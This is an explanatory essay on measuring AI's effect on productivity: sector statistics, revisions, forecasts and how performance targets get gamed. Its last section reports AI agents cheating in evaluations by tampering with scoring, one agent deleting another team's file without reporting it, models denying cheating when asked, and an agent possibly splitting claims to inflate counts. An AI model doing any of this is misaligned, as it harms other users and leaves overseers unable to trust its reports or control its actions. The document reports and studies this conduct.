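### Free tools

Many people pay nothing for AI. Coyle and Poquiz calculate that in May 2025 about 3 percent of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users were paying subscribers. The implications for productivity depend on where people use AI.

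If a claims handler uses a free chatbot at work, the insurer's output includes the extra settlements, but the chatbot isn't counted as an input, so the insurer's TFP looks slightly too high. If the handler uses the chatbot at home to plan a holiday, GDP excludes the benefit by design. Byrne and colleagues compare free online services to watching television or playing football with one's children. People combine their own time with something they have bought to produce something they value but don't sell, which can improve their lives without raising any industry's productivity.

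Consumer surplus is the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay. Economists can estimate it with experiments that ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. A cruder method values free accounts at the price of paid ones. At $20 a month, the roughly 385 million free users in May 2025 would have received about $92 billion worth of service a year worldwide. The true value could be higher or lower, because the free version does less than the paid one, but some people would pay more than $20 rather than lose it.

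Costs can also go unrecorded. Brookings mentions greater exposure to cyberattacks and the losses of writers and artists whose work AI companies used for training. Counting the hidden benefits without these costs would be as misleading as the present account.

### The missing trillions

Economists have already tested the idea that digital technology makes people much better off in ways the statistics miss. US labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2015, just as smartphones and social networks were spreading. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, a paper he published in final form in 2017, asked how much output would have to be missing for the slowdown to be an illusion. His measure for the whole economy grew 0.324 percentage points a quarter more slowly than before, for 43 quarters:

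$$1.00324^{43} \approx 1.15$$

GDP in 2015 would have been 15 percent higher without the slowdown, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, the statistics would have had to omit nearly all of that output.

Syverson looked for the missing $2.7 trillion of output in several places. Productivity growth had slowed in 29 of 30 countries, and the slowdown was no worse where digital technology made up more of the economy or more households had broadband. Most estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet came to less than 5 percent of the missing output. The largest, which put a generous value on the time people spend online, came to $842 billion, less than a third. If the industries that make and run digital technology had produced all of the missing output, their real value added would have grown about six times as much as the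 statistics showed.

He also compared GDP with gross domestic income. The two should be equal, but statisticians calculate them from different data. If companies were paying staff to make things they gave away, incomes should exceed recorded output. Incomes did exceed output, but the gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than wages.

Byrne and colleagues corrected the statistics directly, using better price indexes for computers and communications equipment, counting more intangible investment, and making rough allowances for internet quality, online shopping and other changes. The corrections raised measured labour productivity growth after 2004, but they raised growth from 1995 to 2004 more, so the slowdown became slightly larger. The United States made more of its own computers in the earlier period, so errors in their prices had a larger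 effect on GDP then. Productivity growth also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retail and manufacturing.

Syverson is also one of the three economists who developed the J-curve, and the two findings are compatible. In the 2018 working paper, counting intangibles raised estimated annual TFP growth after 2004 from 0.40 to 0.85 percent, but it also raised the estimate for the preceding decade from 1.63 to 2.53 percent. Unrecorded capital can therefore make the measured level of productivity much too low for a long time without explaining why growth slowed.

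None of this rules out large hidden gains from AI, which hardly existed as a product in 2015, but the same arithmetic can be used to test claims of such gains. For US statistics to understate annual growth by one percentage point for five years, they would have to omit about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.5 trillion a year. The $92 billion for free ChatGPT accounts worldwide is about 6 percent of that. If a sector with a million full-time workers is putting 5 percent of its output into unrecorded assets, the equivalent of about 50,000 full-time workers must be building them. A survey of employers could check this.

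### Putting a date on delayed gains

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect AI's effects sooner than those of electricity, whose decades-long delay in factories is sometimes used to excuse any delay with AI. Steam engine production reached 4 percent of British GDP only about a century after the technology appeared, whereas software production and delivery already have about that share in some economies. An improvement in how people make software therefore affects an industry that is already large.

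They even argue that AI's effect is already visible in the statistics. By their estimate, making and using software accounted for half of the 2 percent annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and for half of its acceleration since 2012–2017. The estimate covers all software, though, and most of what businesses used in those years had little to do with modern AI. Still, it makes it harder to argue that software's contribution can't be seen in the statistics, or that AI's must stay invisible for decades.

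A claim that gains are delayed can be tested once someone specifies how much the investment has to return and by when. If the claims office spends 200 hours a week for a year, it invests 10,400 hours. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a system that lasts three years has to save about 80 hours a week to recover that investment, which is 2 percent of the office's time. If the next generation of AI makes the system obsolete after one year, it has to save 220 hours a week, or 5.5 percent. AI changes quickly, so the shorter life is a real possibility. A manager who expects the gains to take many years therefore also has to explain why the system will still be useful by then.

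Suppose the office builds its system during 2027 and expects it to last three years. The manager could publish these signs before starting:

| Date | If the gains were only delayed | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | Building takes fewer than 50 hours a week, and staff use the system for most claims | Building still takes about 200 hours, so much of it is probably upkeep |
| September 2028 | At least 4,149 correct settlements a week in 4,000 hours | About 4,067, which the office would reach just by stopping the work |
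| March 2029 | Offices that built a system in 2027 are ahead of similar offices that didn't, by more than before | No difference, or a lead that already existed in 2026 |

The target of 4,149 settlements is the 4,067 that the office would reach without the system plus those that staff can make in the 80 hours the system must save. If the office misses the target, the manager should also correct the earlier figure of 7.0 percent, because the work done in the 200 hours was worth less than the time it took.

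For a whole sector, the test needs more time and a comparison between industries. If AI's gains are only delayed, the industries that adopted it first should see productivity accelerate first, after their spending on new systems levels off. Brookings proposes an index of AI use by industry, based on the amount of text and other material that vendors' models process, which could help show when each industry adopted AI. An agency could name the early and late industries in 2027 and publish the size of the gap it expects between them by the end of 2030. If output per hour in the early group has grown no faster by then, relative to its own past trend, the claim of delay has failed for those industries. Its supporters could still propose a later date, but they should have to explain why the first was wrong.

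## What sector statistics show and what can be credited to AI

US industry statistics now cover 2025, the third full year after the launch of ChatGPT, and they don't yet show a widespread improvement in productivity. According to Targeted News Service, BLS reported on 20 November 2026 that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that it rose in 13 of 21 in 2024. TFP growth in the private nonfarm business sector slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025.

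Output per hour did somewhat better. BLS's *News Releases* for 2025 list increases in 91 of 161 industries: 35 of 46 in trade, 41 of 85 in manufacturing and mining, and 15 of 30 selected service industries.

Two other findings look more promising for AI. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis posted on 22 October, calculates that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. In the whole economy, it rose 2.2 percent. The information sector includes software publishers, broadcasters, telecommunications companies and data centres.

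The second finding comes from *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, in which BLS economists Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas calculated the share of tasks in each of 59 industries that people could finish in less than half the time with a language model and related software. The more exposed industries had clearly faster growth in output per hour from 2021 to 2024. The relationship with TFP growth was also positive but not statistically significant.

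To credit AI with a rise in productivity in the industries exposed to it, researchers have to show that the rise is real, that it wouldn't have happened anyway, and that it came from using AI. There are other possible explanations to rule out at each step.

### Revisions

Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reports a BLS estimate that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. By 24 March 2026 the estimate had fallen to 1.8 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The estimate of growth over the four quarters changed less, from 2.8 to 2.5 percent, but that 0.3-point revision could easily be as large as the whole effect of AI in a year.

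The economist Alex Imas wrote in the first version of an online review that the productivity gains found in individual studies were not yet showing up in national data. A large upward revision to the data changed Imas's mind, and in March 2026 Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the data were showing signs of AI gains. That may be right, but a later revision could remove the evidence.

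Hours can be mismeasured as well as output. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) points out that the records BLS uses to correct its employment figures leave out unauthorized immigrants. If these immigrants are still working but drop out of the count, measured hours will be too low and measured productivity too high.

Industry figures can also be revised or discontinued. BLS revised its 2024 industry TFP figures three months after publishing them. In August 2026 it stopped publishing output per hour for accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services because its source data had changed. Researchers would particularly want to look for effects of AI in those industries.

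### Earlier trends

The information sector was growing quickly long before ChatGPT. According to FRED Blog, the sector's output per worker grew by an average of 7.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2026, so at most about 6 of the 13.7 points are unusual. The rest of the economy also had a better year than usual.

Software publishers show how much depends on the starting date. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), their output per hour rose by 12.9 percent in 2025, the largest gain of any service industry in the release. Their long-run average is 9.7 percent a year. But they had managed only 4.0 percent in 2024, and over the two years together

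$$\sqrt{1.040 \times 1.129} - 1 \approx 8.4\%\ \text{a year}$$

which is below the long-run average. One could describe the same industry as booming with AI or as catching up after a poor year.

The Productivity Institute estimates that trend growth in national productivity rose from below 2.0 percent a year between 2009 and 2019 to 2.5 percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI's effects on national productivity growth appear small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

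AI can't have caused an acceleration that began before firms used it. Timing is weaker evidence about the latest quarters, because an older cause may have faded while AI took its place. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, and they expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity. Syverson (2026) likewise considers it too early to be sure.

### More equipment, fewer people or a different mix

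Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment. Pabilonia and colleagues estimate that an industry with 50 percent of its tasks exposed to AI increased its computers and communications equipment by about 7 percentage points more than one with 20 percent exposed. This would explain why exposure is more clearly associated with output per hour than with TFP.

The first published figures for the information sector in 2024 show the same pattern. BLS reported that output rose 4.1 percent while labour input fell 0.9 percent, so output per unit of labour rose about 5 percent. But capital input grew 6.5 percent, and TFP grew only 0.8 percent.

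AI can raise output without raising TFP. BLS's *Productivity and Super Intelligence* explains that its statistics capture AI use only implicitly, through the software firms use in production. If an insurer spends $1 million a year on AI software and gets $1 million of extra output from it, the gain appears as a contribution from capital and TFP doesn't change. AI software raises TFP only if it adds more to output than it costs.

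Output per hour can also rise because firms cut staff. At US railroads it rose 11.3 percent in 2025, almost as much as at software publishers, but output grew only 2.3 percent while hours fell 8.0 percent. Those figures alone don't show whether the railroads became more efficient or postponed work such as maintenance.

Layoffs could make productivity figures especially misleading in software. A company that dismisses half its developers can keep selling the program they wrote, so its output per hour jumps immediately, and the damage appears years later when the program is out of date. Layoffs probably aren't the main explanation for the 2025 productivity gain, though, because software publishers' hours fell by only 0.7 percent that year while their output rose by 12.1 percent.

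Productivity may also have risen because firms used their existing capacity more fully. When orders recover, a wholesaler can send more goods through the same warehouse with the same lorries. Wholesale trade led the TFP ranking in 2025, but the first published figures for 2024 showed its TFP falling by 1.2 percent, so part of the gain may be a rebound. In 2025 its output grew by 3.1 percent and its hours fell by 1.2 percent. AI may have helped with ordering and stock control, but a good year for wholesalers would produce similar figures without it.

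Finally, a change in the mix of businesses can raise a sector's average output per worker. Suppose a sector has 50 software workers who each produce $300,000 a year and 50 telephone workers who each produce $100,000. The average is $200,000. If ten telephone workers leave and their output is lost, the average rises 5.6 percent to about $211,000, although nobody produces more than before. The information sector includes both kinds of business. In 2025, output per hour fell by 10.8 percent at wired telephone and internet carriers while it rose fast at software publishers.

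### The data-centre boom

The information sector also includes many of the companies that make AI and run its data centres. A data centre needs few staff once built, so the sector's output per worker rises as data centres become a larger part of it. Carollo and colleagues add that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth may therefore come from selling AI, rather than from newspapers or cable channels getting more done with it.

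On the other hand, software prices have risen, and Carollo and colleagues think this may partly reflect new AI features. If the price index counts this improvement in quality as inflation, the statistics understate the industry's real output.

Building data centres also adds to GDP, but by less than the amount spent, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a US data centre and $70 million of that pays for foreign chips and equipment, only $30 million adds to US GDP.

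Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in data-centre investment at a time when most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The production generated by this investment counts toward GDP even if nobody works more productively with AI, and it could fade if the investment stopped.

### Comparing industries before and after

The most direct test of AI's effect in the official accounts comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, applied difference in differences to 61 private industries:

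$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta \, (D_s \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the productivity growth of industry $i$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between industries, and $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever affected all of them in a given year. $D_s$ is 1 for industries in the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 in 2022 and 2023. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra growth in AI-intensive industries after 2021, estimated at about 2 percentage points a year for TFP and about 1 point for output per hour.

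The averages behind the estimate are less impressive:

| Average growth, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Output per hour in the AI-intensive industries grew almost exactly as fast as before, so nearly all of their gain relative to other industries came from a slowdown in the others. The method assumes that the AI-intensive industries would have slowed just as much without AI. That is doubtful because restaurants, airlines and factories were still recovering from the pandemic in those years.

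The label "AI-intensive" also overstates how much AI these sectors used. A sector could qualify if about 7 percent of its firms reported using AI, and firms that had only tested it counted as users. Nearly half of the "after" period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

When Highfill and Samuels defined the AI-intensive group by AI use in 2018, neither productivity result was statistically significant. The only change to the group was that finance and insurance replaced education, while the other four sectors, including information and professional services, stayed the same. The results therefore depend on one sector, which makes them weak evidence. Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary, and they did not try to separate the makers of AI from its users.

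In a later paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find that AI-intensive industries also charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. One would expect lower prices if AI cut costs and firms passed on the savings because of competition, so this finding slightly strengthens the case for crediting AI, although the same doubts about the grouping apply.

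### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years.

If the other 11 percent of firms had all gained 5 percent, the average gain would be about 0.55 percent over three years, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. That fits the small effect Carollo and colleagues found. But an executive whose sales vary by 10 percent a year is unlikely to notice a 1 percent gain from AI, and may sensibly answer "none".

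The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 percent. On average, the executives expected output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment.

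*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of US executives, is more positive. It found that executives report productivity gains, but that measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. If so, some of the extra demand may come from competitors, and the sector as a whole would then gain less than its firms report.

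Neither survey provides much evidence about the most recent AI agents. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, much of the increase came in early 2026, after Yotzov and colleagues had finished their interviews.

### Projections are not measurements

Many of the figures that people quote for AI's effect on productivity are forecasts. The best known comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which uses a short formula:

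$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of GDP affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If AI cuts costs by 20 percent for tasks that make up 10 percent of GDP, the economy can produce the same output with 2 percent fewer resources.

Acemoglu took a study in which about 20 percent of work tasks were exposed to AI. From another study, of computer vision, came the assumption that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. The affected share is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent. For the savings, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, the 14 percent gain among customer service agents and a 40 percent gain in a writing task, which gives 27 percent. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent:

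$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The result is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024). Their median estimate is 0.68 points a year, ten times as much, and their range runs from 0.07 to 1.24. The three main inputs multiply one another, so moderate disagreements about each produce a huge disagreement about the result. For example, suppose that 60 percent of tasks are exposed instead of 20, firms automate 46 percent of them instead of 23, and costs fall by 25 percent instead of 14.4. These numbers are only an illustration, but the gain over ten years becomes

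$$0.60 \times 0.46 \times 0.25 = 6.9\%$$

Economists still disagree about the size of the gains. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Acemoglu's view that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" and Brynjolfsson's view that AI is creating the potential for massive ones. Acemoglu's inputs reflect what AI could do around 2023. Agents now complete much longer and more varied tasks, so a forecast made today should probably assume that AI affects a larger share of tasks, though the result would still be a forecast rather than a measurement.

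In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief estimated AI's productivity gains by combining each industry's exposure to AI with an assumed adoption rate and the size of gains in experiments. They expect the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology, and much smaller ones where most work is manual. For the whole economy, they project that AI will contribute 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per hour.

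In a simplified version of the calculation, gains differ between industries only because different shares of their tasks are exposed to AI. Suppose AI saves 30 percent on each task it is used for, and firms use it for 40 percent of the tasks they could. An industry with 60 percent of its tasks exposed gains 0.6 × 0.4 × 30, or 7.2 percent, and one with 20 percent exposed gains 2.4 percent.

The total also depends on demand. If banking becomes much cheaper but people don't want much more of it, banking shrinks as a share of spending, and industries where AI helps less have more weight in the total. The OECD's estimate of the gain for the whole economy is lower because it includes this effect.

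Such projections help with planning and show which assumptions matter most. But if an agency multiplied finance's exposure to AI by the gains measured in experiments and published the result as "AI's contribution to finance," it would report a gain even in a year when output per hour in finance fell.

### Patterns that would make a credible case

No single comparison can exclude every rival explanation, but each one implies something that analysts can check:

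| Pattern in the data | Explanation it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Growth speeds up after an industry adopts AI, and not before | Earlier trends |
| Among equally exposed industries, those that use AI more gain more | Something else that exposed industries have in common, such as remote work |
| TFP rises as well as output per hour | More equipment per worker |
| Output rises or prices fall, and the gain lasts after staff cuts end | Layoffs |
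| The gain lasts when demand is weak | Harder use of capacity |
| The gain appears within narrowly defined industries | A change in industry mix |
| The gain remains without the makers of AI and the data centres | The investment boom |
| The same industries gain in countries that build few data centres | Errors or events peculiar to the United States |

Testing for the second pattern requires better data on AI use, since two equally exposed industries may use AI very differently. The questions in the surveys that Highfill and Samuels used changed from year to year, and in 2022 about a quarter of firms didn't know whether they used AI.

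Another check is to compare firms' reasons for adopting AI with what later happens in their industries. If an industry adopts AI to save labour, its hours should fall relative to output. According to TechInformed's report on a July 2026 BEA paper, early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match later changes in their industries.

Even good data would need time, because productivity varies so much from one industry to another. Across the 30 service industries in BLS's August release, growth in 2025 has a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points. If an analyst compares the 15 most exposed with the 15 least exposed, the standard error of the difference is

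$$5.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{15}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

The gap would have to be about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance in a single year. With all 161 industries and the same variation among them, it would have to be about 1.7 points. Averaging over five years would reduce that to roughly 0.75 points a year, provided that random variation in one year doesn't carry over into the next.

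The weak results so far are therefore consistent with a real and valuable gain of half a percentage point a year in exposed industries. The calculation also casts doubt on the strongest result in AI's favour, the link between AI and output per hour across 59 industries. A link strong enough to stand out after only three years is probably larger than AI could have produced by 2024, when most firms used it lightly or not at all. Much of it must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the extra equipment those industries bought.

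## How productivity targets are gamed

The errors in the claims manager's figures so far have all been honest mistakes. Once a bonus, a budget or a sale depends on the figure, people also have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

Suppose head office promises the claims office a bonus for settling more claims. Handlers could then split one claim into two, for example by opening separate claims for a ceiling and a carpet ruined by the same burst pipe. If they do this with one claim in twenty, 4,200 settlements a week become 4,410. The gain over the original 4,000 rises from 5 percent to about 10 percent, although claimants receive no extra service. Adjusting for quality doesn't correct this. If 92 percent of settlements are still correct, the number of correct ones rises from 3,864 to about 4,057, and the quality-adjusted gain rises from 1.7 percent to 6.8 percent.

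This is gaming, which means improving a measured figure without improving what the figure stands for.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about gaming while writing about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Before the bonus, the number of settlements was a good guide to how many households the office had helped, because nobody had a reason to split claims. Ten years of records from before the bonus are no evidence that the number will remain a good guide after it.

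In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law covers damage to the work as well as to the figure. Some American cities, for example, judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some that other people had committed. These confessions improved the police figures but distorted sentencing.

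Neither law predicts how large the damage will be. That depends on what the measure leaves out, how strong the reward is and how easily people can change the figure.

### Rewarding only part of a job

Gaming doesn't require dishonesty. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed mathematically that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties, rewarding those duties makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from the rest.

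Suppose a claims handler spends 36 hours a week settling 40 claims and four hours checking them. On a fixed wage, the handler doesn't mind how the hours are divided and does what the manager asks. The manager then offers a $5 bonus for each claim settled. Checking earns nothing, so the handler stops doing it, and the error rate rises from 5 to 20 percent. The bonus also makes the handler work 5 percent faster.

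| | Fixed wage | $5 per settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Hours settling claims | 36 | 40 |
| Hours checking | 4 | 0 |
| Settlements | 40 | 46.7 |
| Correct settlements | 38 | 37.3 |

Measured productivity rises by 17 percent while the number of correct settlements falls by 2 percent, and the manager pays $233 a week in bonuses. A smaller bonus wouldn't solve the problem, because a handler who is indifferent between settling and checking will stop checking for even ten cents a claim.

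Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus at all, even if workers respond strongly to pay. The proof assumes that the unmeasured work is essential, so that the job is worth nothing without it. When the worker does some of both kinds of work, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2 \, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

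Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The $C$ terms describe how doing more of one kind of work changes the effort that each kind requires, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. The term $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error in the measure, so the reward should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

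If an extra unit of measured work is worth $10 but displaces 0.8 units of other work worth $15 each, the net value is 10 − 12 = −2 dollars, and the manager should pay no bonus. The best bonus is larger when the two kinds of work support each other. For example, if settling more claims makes it easier for handlers to spot errors, $C_{12}$ is negative.

### Choosing the day to count

US job-training programmes rewarded results for decades, so researchers know a good deal about how local managers responded. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, training centres could earn extra money by meeting standards such as the share of trainees employed when they left the programme. A centre could wait up to 90 days after a trainee's course ended to record their departure.

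In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke explain how centres used this freedom. The best strategy was to record trainees with jobs immediately and delay recording the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out. This timing raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent. The additional jobs were real, but some people would have found them without the centre's help, and others may have lost them soon afterwards.

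Centres also had a choice to make at the end of each year, when they still had some jobless former trainees on the books. With $N$ trainees already counted, $N_e$ of them in work, and a required employment rate of $S$, the number of jobless trainees a centre could add without missing the standard was

$$n = \frac{N_e}{S} - N$$

Suppose the standard requires 60 percent of counted trainees to be in work, and a centre has counted 200, of whom 126 are in work. It can add 126 ÷ 0.6 − 200 = 10 jobless trainees this year and still meet the standard, so its best strategy is to add those 10 and hold the rest over until next year. If only 110 were in work, the centre would miss the standard anyway, so its best strategy would be to add all its jobless trainees now, leaving none to lower next year's rate. Courty and Marschke found that centres behaved much like this.

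Courty and Marschke conclude that this manipulation used up resources that could have gone into training. The training raised earnings less at centres that manipulated the timing of their reports more, and centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year.

Officials responded by dropping a measure of cost per job placement, which they believed discouraged longer courses, and by checking employment some time after people had left the programme. There is some evidence that centres then turned to "quick fixes", such as transport allowances that helped people keep a job until the check.

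Payment by results can also have benefits. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch job-placement providers whose contracts gradually moved to paying only for results. Placements rose among people who were easier to employ, although the jobs didn't last any longer. The providers favoured easier clients, but this had little effect on the outcomes.

### Ambulances and waiting lists

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began giving public health care organisations star ratings based on about 50 targets. Managers with poor results risked public shame and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no comparable system, which provides a rough counterfactual. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the reported improvements with the evidence of gaming.

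The improvements were large. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. Once the target counted heavily towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. By March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

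Gaming was common too. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. A graph of such a service's response times had a suspicious spike at eight minutes instead of a gradual decline. The share of emergencies that services classified as life-threatening also ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50. Hospital emergency departments were supposed to keep patients for less than four hours, and some made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the target.

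One eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards any target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect whenever a reward covers only part of a service.

Bevan and Hood cite studies that found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of organisations, but nobody had audited the data systematically. They conclude that it is impossible to know how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

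Patient surveys provide a rough check on the waiting times hospitals reported for emergency departments. According to the hospitals, the share of patients who spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 77 percent in 2002 to 96 percent in 2004/05. In the surveys, that share rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05. The dates don't match exactly and patients can misremember, but the surveys support about 8 points of the 19-point rise that hospitals reported. The target probably shortened waits, but by much less than the official figures suggest.

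### Savings that departments reported themselves

In 2004 the British government adopted an efficiency programme proposed by Sir Peter Gershon, with a goal of £21.5 billion in annual gains by March 2008. Departments had reported gains of £13.3 billion by September 2006. The National Audit Office's *The Efficiency Programme* (2007) graded them for reliability:

| Auditors' judgement | Amount | Share |
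|---|---|---|
| Fairly represents efficiencies made | £3.5 billion | 26% |
| Represents efficiency, but with measurement problems | £6.7 billion | 51% |
| May represent efficiency, but not yet demonstrated or possibly far off | £3.1 billion | 23% |

A parliamentary committee concluded that 74 percent of the savings were uncertain. The UK Government replied that, according to the auditors, over 75 percent represented efficiency. Both figures come from the same table, but the committee counted the middle row as uncertain, along with the bottom row, while the government counted it as efficiency, along with the top row.

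The auditors blamed many of the problems on weak data systems rather than manipulation, and thought some gains might be understated. But the rules encouraged generous claims by letting departments report savings without subtracting the continuing costs of achieving them. An office that spent £6 million a year on software to save £10 million of staff time could report £10 million, although taxpayers would be only £4 million better off.

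Some savings were clearly real. For example, the Department of Health saved £1.2 billion a year by negotiating lower prices for medicines. But this isn't a productivity gain, because the health service uses the same medicines to treat the same patients. A correct deflator would remove the whole effect. The auditors were also satisfied with the reported cuts in staff numbers, which rested on sound records and consistent definitions. They were less confident about the figures for staff moved to the "front line", partly because nobody had agreed on what the term meant.

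### Who could game an AI benchmark

An AI developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or on the benchmark itself if the questions are public. It can even do the latter by accident, since public questions easily end up in its training data. Teaching contractors did something similar long before AI. In an American experiment that paid them for gains in pupils' test scores, they taught the answers to specific questions on the final test.

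The models can cheat too. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results from a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, in which cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

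The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
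| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences this large could reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each do half of a benchmark's tasks properly. If one cheats on 2 percent of the remaining tasks, the other cheats on 60 percent, and the grader misses it, they score 51 and 80 percent. The cheating rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, though, so they don't measure how often the same models would cheat in a claims office.

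Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. Most of the models the institute tested didn't admit to cheating when asked afterwards, so a benchmark that relies on an agent's own account of its work would miss much of it. In the claims office, an agent told to settle as many claims as possible might start splitting them without anyone suggesting it.

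Employers can create similar problems by rewarding the use of AI or the volume of work. Staff who must show that they use AI can ask it for things nobody needs. When bonuses depend on volume, people can split their work into smaller pieces, although pull requests got larger at the software company that ordered a doubling of output. When improvement is rewarded, staff also benefit from a low baseline. If the claims staff work 4 percent more slowly in the months before the tool arrives, the baseline falls from 4,000 to 3,840 claims, and settling 4,200 counts as a gain of 9.4 percent instead of 5 percent.

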